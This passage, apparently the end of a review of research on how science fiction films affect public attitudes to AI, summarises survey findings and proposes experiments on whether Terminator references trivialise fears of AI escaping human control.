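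None of the studies found that science fiction has a large, general effect on what the public thinks of AI. The American panel survey found no overall link, and reminding Americans of killer robots did not turn them against autonomous weapons. The British and Zurich results suggest that people worry at least as much about jobs, dependence and other more immediate problems as about machines taking over.

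The findings on fans differ. Riek's film-goers liked robots more if they had seen more robot films, and frequent viewers in 2024 were keener on mind uploading, but Young and Carpenter's most dedicated fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons. These findings may not conflict, since a person can want a robot to do the housework and still oppose letting one choose whom to kill. They do show that "attitudes to AI" is too broad to measure. Almost none of the research on films measured how likely people think loss of control is and how soon they expect it, which is what matters most for that risk.

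An experiment on that question would be fairly simple. Researchers could repeat Appel and colleagues' design, replacing *Robot & Frank* with *Ex Machina*, and question people after a day, a month and six months. They would need many more viewers than the 29 who watched *Robot & Frank* in the original study. If a film's effect were as large as that of the Zurich headlines, and answers varied by a typical amount, they would need roughly 400 people per film to have a good chance of detecting it.

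Testing whether film references trivialise AI risk would be cheaper still. Researchers could give everyone the same article about AI escaping human control, adding a mention of *The Terminator* to half the copies and a picture of its metal skeleton to some copies in each half. If the references do trivialise the risk, readers who saw them should rate the danger as less likely or further off. Editors and campaigners have argued about these references for years, but apparently no one has run this experiment.

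Research is also lacking on documentaries such as *The Social Dilemma* and *The AI Doc*, although the trivialisation argument should not apply to them as easily. No one has studied legislators and their staff either, who are few, busy and unlikely to volunteer. The evidence about them consists of anecdotes, such as Reagan's diary or the story of Biden's evening with *Mission: Impossible*.
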